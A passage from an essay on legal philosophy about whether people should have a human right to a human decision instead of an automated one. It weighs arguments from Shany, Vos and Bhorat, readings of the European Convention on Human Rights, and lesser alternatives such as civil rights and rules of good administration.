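Shany argued in *From digital rights to international human rights* in December 2023 that the right to a human decision was well on its way to becoming a human right. He distinguished human rights from the ordinary rights that internet users and customers have under data protection law. Everyone has human rights, nobody loses them through status or conduct, and states must uphold them, which includes protecting people from companies. To win this standing for a new right, he said, advocates usually make moral claims for it, analyse a practical problem that it would solve, and show broad political support.

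Lawmakers have argued for human decisions on moral grounds, citing the danger of arbitrary power, discrimination, and the lack of accountability or any chance to take part. They also appeal to dignity, arguing that machines lack empathy and deal with people's "data shadows" instead of the people themselves. The practical problem is that AI is spreading quickly with uncertain effects, for example in police facial recognition and in tools that advise judges. As for political support, 31 states had by then ratified an updated Council of Europe convention on data protection that contains a version of the right, though it needed 38 to enter into force. A similar African Union convention had taken effect that June with 15 states. Shany acknowledged that the laws disagreed about which decisions the right covers and what it requires, and that its advocates had generally not yet claimed broad support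 across nations.

Most of these claims concern faults that a better machine might avoid, or a chance to take part, which a language model can offer. Only the appeal to dignity still applies in the matched cases, and the first woman's official may have dealt with no more than a data shadow, because he only read her file.

Political support for a rule does not show that it is just, since states agreed for centuries that people could own slaves. Shany (2023) acknowledges this in *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision*, calling his criteria "mostly descriptive". They identify how lawmakers have justified new rights, not how they ought to. The number of countries with such a rule also overstates how widely governments have thought about the matter. The European rule grew out of the French law of 1978, and EU members then had to write it into their own laws, so many of the national laws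 reflect a single decision.

Adoption carries some weight because it suggests that governments think they can accept the duty, and the Chinese and African laws make it harder to dismiss the concern as European. Enough adoption could also create a legal human right, whatever philosophers conclude. The woman who received the machine's letter could then take the state to court, but people could still disagree about whether the state had wronged her before the right became law.

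By 2025, Shany had examined the laws more closely and found that they fell short of human rights. The GDPR applies only where there is some connection with the EU and has broad exceptions, including one for people who consent. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights was never binding, and the government has since abandoned it. None of these instruments gives people a claim before a regional human rights court. He therefore argued for a new international bill of rights for AI, which would begin as a non-binding declaration, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did in 1948. The experts he consulted broadly agreed that a global treaty was unlikely but disagreed about whether a new bill was essential.

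Consent is less of a problem for his case than it looks. A defendant who pleads guilty gives up a trial but keeps the right to one if the police arrest him again. Someone could likewise let a machine decide a loan application without losing the right to a human decision next time. The danger is routine consent, which Vos compared to accepting cookies.

In December, the University of Oxford (2025) published a list of proposed rights that puts both claims under one heading. People could opt out of fully automated decisions on important issues, and would keep access to human oversight and "human-to-human interaction". Combining the claims makes them harder to assess, because a good argument for giving the pensioner a visitor does not show that a person must decide Dobbs' hours.

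### The same conditions applied to a human decision

Griffin's account gives little support to a right to a human decision as such. Dobbs can plan her life around correct hours whoever or whatever sets them, so her agency is intact. Nickel's list gives more support because it covers severely degrading and severely unfair treatment. If punishment expresses blame and a machine cannot mean that blame, a prisoner might say that being sentenced by a machine degrades him. A woman whose tax refund a machine calculated correctly could not plausibly say the same.

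The right would be new, but that is not a serious objection to calling it a human right. Raz thought a human right need only belong to everyone alive today, and even the right to a fair trial would have been of no use to cave dwellers.

Even where the interest is real, the duty may be a heavy burden, and when the machine is more accurate, some of that burden falls on other affected people, who get more wrong decisions. Human rights can also support using the machine. Shany notes that people may demand AI systems as part of their right to health or to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. If so, a patient who wants the best available diagnosis also has a human right on her side, and a hospital cannot dismiss her claim as a budget matter.

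Feasibility varies by country. Vos described a 2024 conference in Lausanne where one speaker explained that judges in China use AI to manage large caseloads and keep their judgments consistent, and a Senegalese judge worried that foreign technology could recolonise African courts. Where judges are scarce, a defendant in a civil claim might have to choose between a machine's judgment next month and a human one in five years. A universal right has to make sense for that defendant as well as for one in a country with enough judges.

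A duty must also be clear enough that people can tell when a state has broken it. *The right to human decision* warns that the line between human and AI decisions is already blurred, and that mixed arrangements will blur it further. A state whose judges sign drafts written by AI could claim to comply.

As a starting point for debate, Vos suggested a narrower fundamental right to "material human consideration" of decisions that require empathy or emotional intelligence. His examples were whether to take a child from its parents, whether to switch off life support, how far provocation should reduce the seriousness of a murder, and how to weigh emotional mitigation in sentencing. The word "material" is meant to exclude the official who signs a long list. Vos admitted that it is hard to say which decisions need empathy, since even a correct calculation of damages can distress an injured pedestrian.

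A right this narrow meets the conditions much better. Anyone may face a criminal charge, the interest is strongest when someone is assigning blame, and states already employ judges. The life support example is harder to defend, because a machine that predicted recovery more accurately might save people whom a compassionate doctor would let die. The right would also do little for Dobbs. Vos puts the calculation of benefits at the mechanical end of his spectrum, and a government would surely classify home care the same way, although someone still has to judge how much help Dobbs needs.

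### Fair trials and private life

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights may already include a narrow right to a human judge, because it entitles everyone to a fair hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal. Vos doubts this, since people may one day be able to demonstrate that an AI system is fair and impartial. It is harder still to argue that a tribunal lacks independence when a human judge decides with a machine's advice.

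The doubt is reasonable if those two words carry the whole meaning of the article. But its drafters in 1950 must have pictured a tribunal as a group of human beings. A court could treat that as part of what "tribunal" means or as an assumption nobody had reason to examine. On the first reading, Article 6 would already guarantee a human judge in criminal trials. It would also guarantee human review in some benefit disputes, since the European Court of Human Rights has applied it to many of those. It would not entitle anyone to have a human make the first decision at a welfare office.

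The court has read Article 8, which protects private and family life, more broadly. In a 2024 case brought by a group of older Swiss women, it relied on the article to require protection against climate change. Vos still doubts that even an imaginative reading would cover automated decisions. Shany (2025), in *How far can you go?*, explains why the article fits them badly. An algorithm that reads Dobbs' file intrudes on her private life about as much as a nurse who reads it, so what she loses when the algorithm takes over is not privacy.

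In the SCHUFA case on credit scores, the advocate general advising the EU's Court of Justice linked the protection against automated decisions to the rights to private life and data protection in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The court ruled for greater protection without mentioning the Charter. Shany thinks the omission may reflect uncertainty about whether the Charter's language extends to this protection, though courts often leave out arguments they do not need.

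The right to respect for private life is a better fit for human contact, as the EU's ethics advisers recognised, but it is more useful for stopping a state from cutting off someone's contact with others than for making the state send visitors. The ban on inhuman or degrading treatment could also help in extreme cases, such as a care home that left machines to look after residents in humiliating conditions.

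Relying on existing rights to avoid inflation can make those rights vaguer. Shany observes that courts and UN bodies have already used the right to privacy to cover police searches, reputation, reproductive choices, air pollution and forced evictions. He calls the result a "mega-human right" and thinks it gives people little guidance about what they may or must do. If courts extend it to automated decisions, they add no new right but make this one vaguer still. Judges who stretch a treaty this way also make choices that states never agreed to, which can provoke a backlash. Alston's concern about careless additions therefore applies to interpretation as well as to new treaties.

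In *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*, Vos (2025) suggested considering whether and how to amend the Convention. In February 2026, according to New Law Journal's *Sir Geoffrey Vos on justice in the machine age* (2026), he said that human judges must be central to final decisions affecting people's lives, but that the question of which decisions people should always make still needed an urgent answer.

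### Something less than a human right

A claim can deserve protection without being a human right. Bhorat, in *The Right To Be Free From Automation*, proposes a qualified right that would protect three abilities: to work, to know the source of what we consume, and to make our own decisions. One of his examples is the South African supermarket chain Pick n Pay, which tried self-service tills in 2016 and dropped them after the country's largest union federation threatened a boycott. Bhorat (2023), in *Automation Anxiety*, adds that such a right can start without state enforcement, as a socially legitimate entitlement that people assert through unions, campaigns and, later, legislation.

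This is a realistic account of how people resist machines, and it would sometimes protect human contact as a side effect, since a shop that keeps its cashiers also keeps somebody for the widower to talk to. It is less convincing about decisions. Bhorat wants people to keep the final say in decisions that affect them, but Dobbs never had the final say, even when a nurse set her hours. His right also covers jobs, food-style labels for digital content and welfare decisions, so it would be as vague as privacy if a court had to apply it. He bases it partly on people's anxiety about automation, but that anxiety is more a reason to look into a practice than proof that the practice wrongs them.

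A civil right, which a legislature creates for people in its own country, would be more definite. Legislators could name the decisions it covers, set the standard of human involvement and revise both as machines improve. But they could also repeal it, and the people who most need protection from automated decisions, such as prisoners and benefit claimants, seldom have much influence over legislatures. A human right is meant to be harder to remove for that reason.

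The most modest option is a rule of good administration, which governs how public bodies make decisions without implying that everyone has a right to be treated that way. In *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian minister broke such a rule by relying on a summary, and the court reached that conclusion without needing a theory of human dignity. According to Shany, Italy's 2025 law on AI keeps final responsibility for administrative decisions with a public official. An agency could go further and require the official who signs a refusal to read the claimant's own letter first.

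This rule would suit Dobbs' case better in some ways than a right to a human decision, because it would also bind a nurse using a printed table. A court could enforce it by cancelling the decision and sending it back. Its main limit is that it binds only public bodies, so a legislature would have to act to help a man whose insurer refuses to pay for a drug or whose employer dismisses him on a machine's advice.
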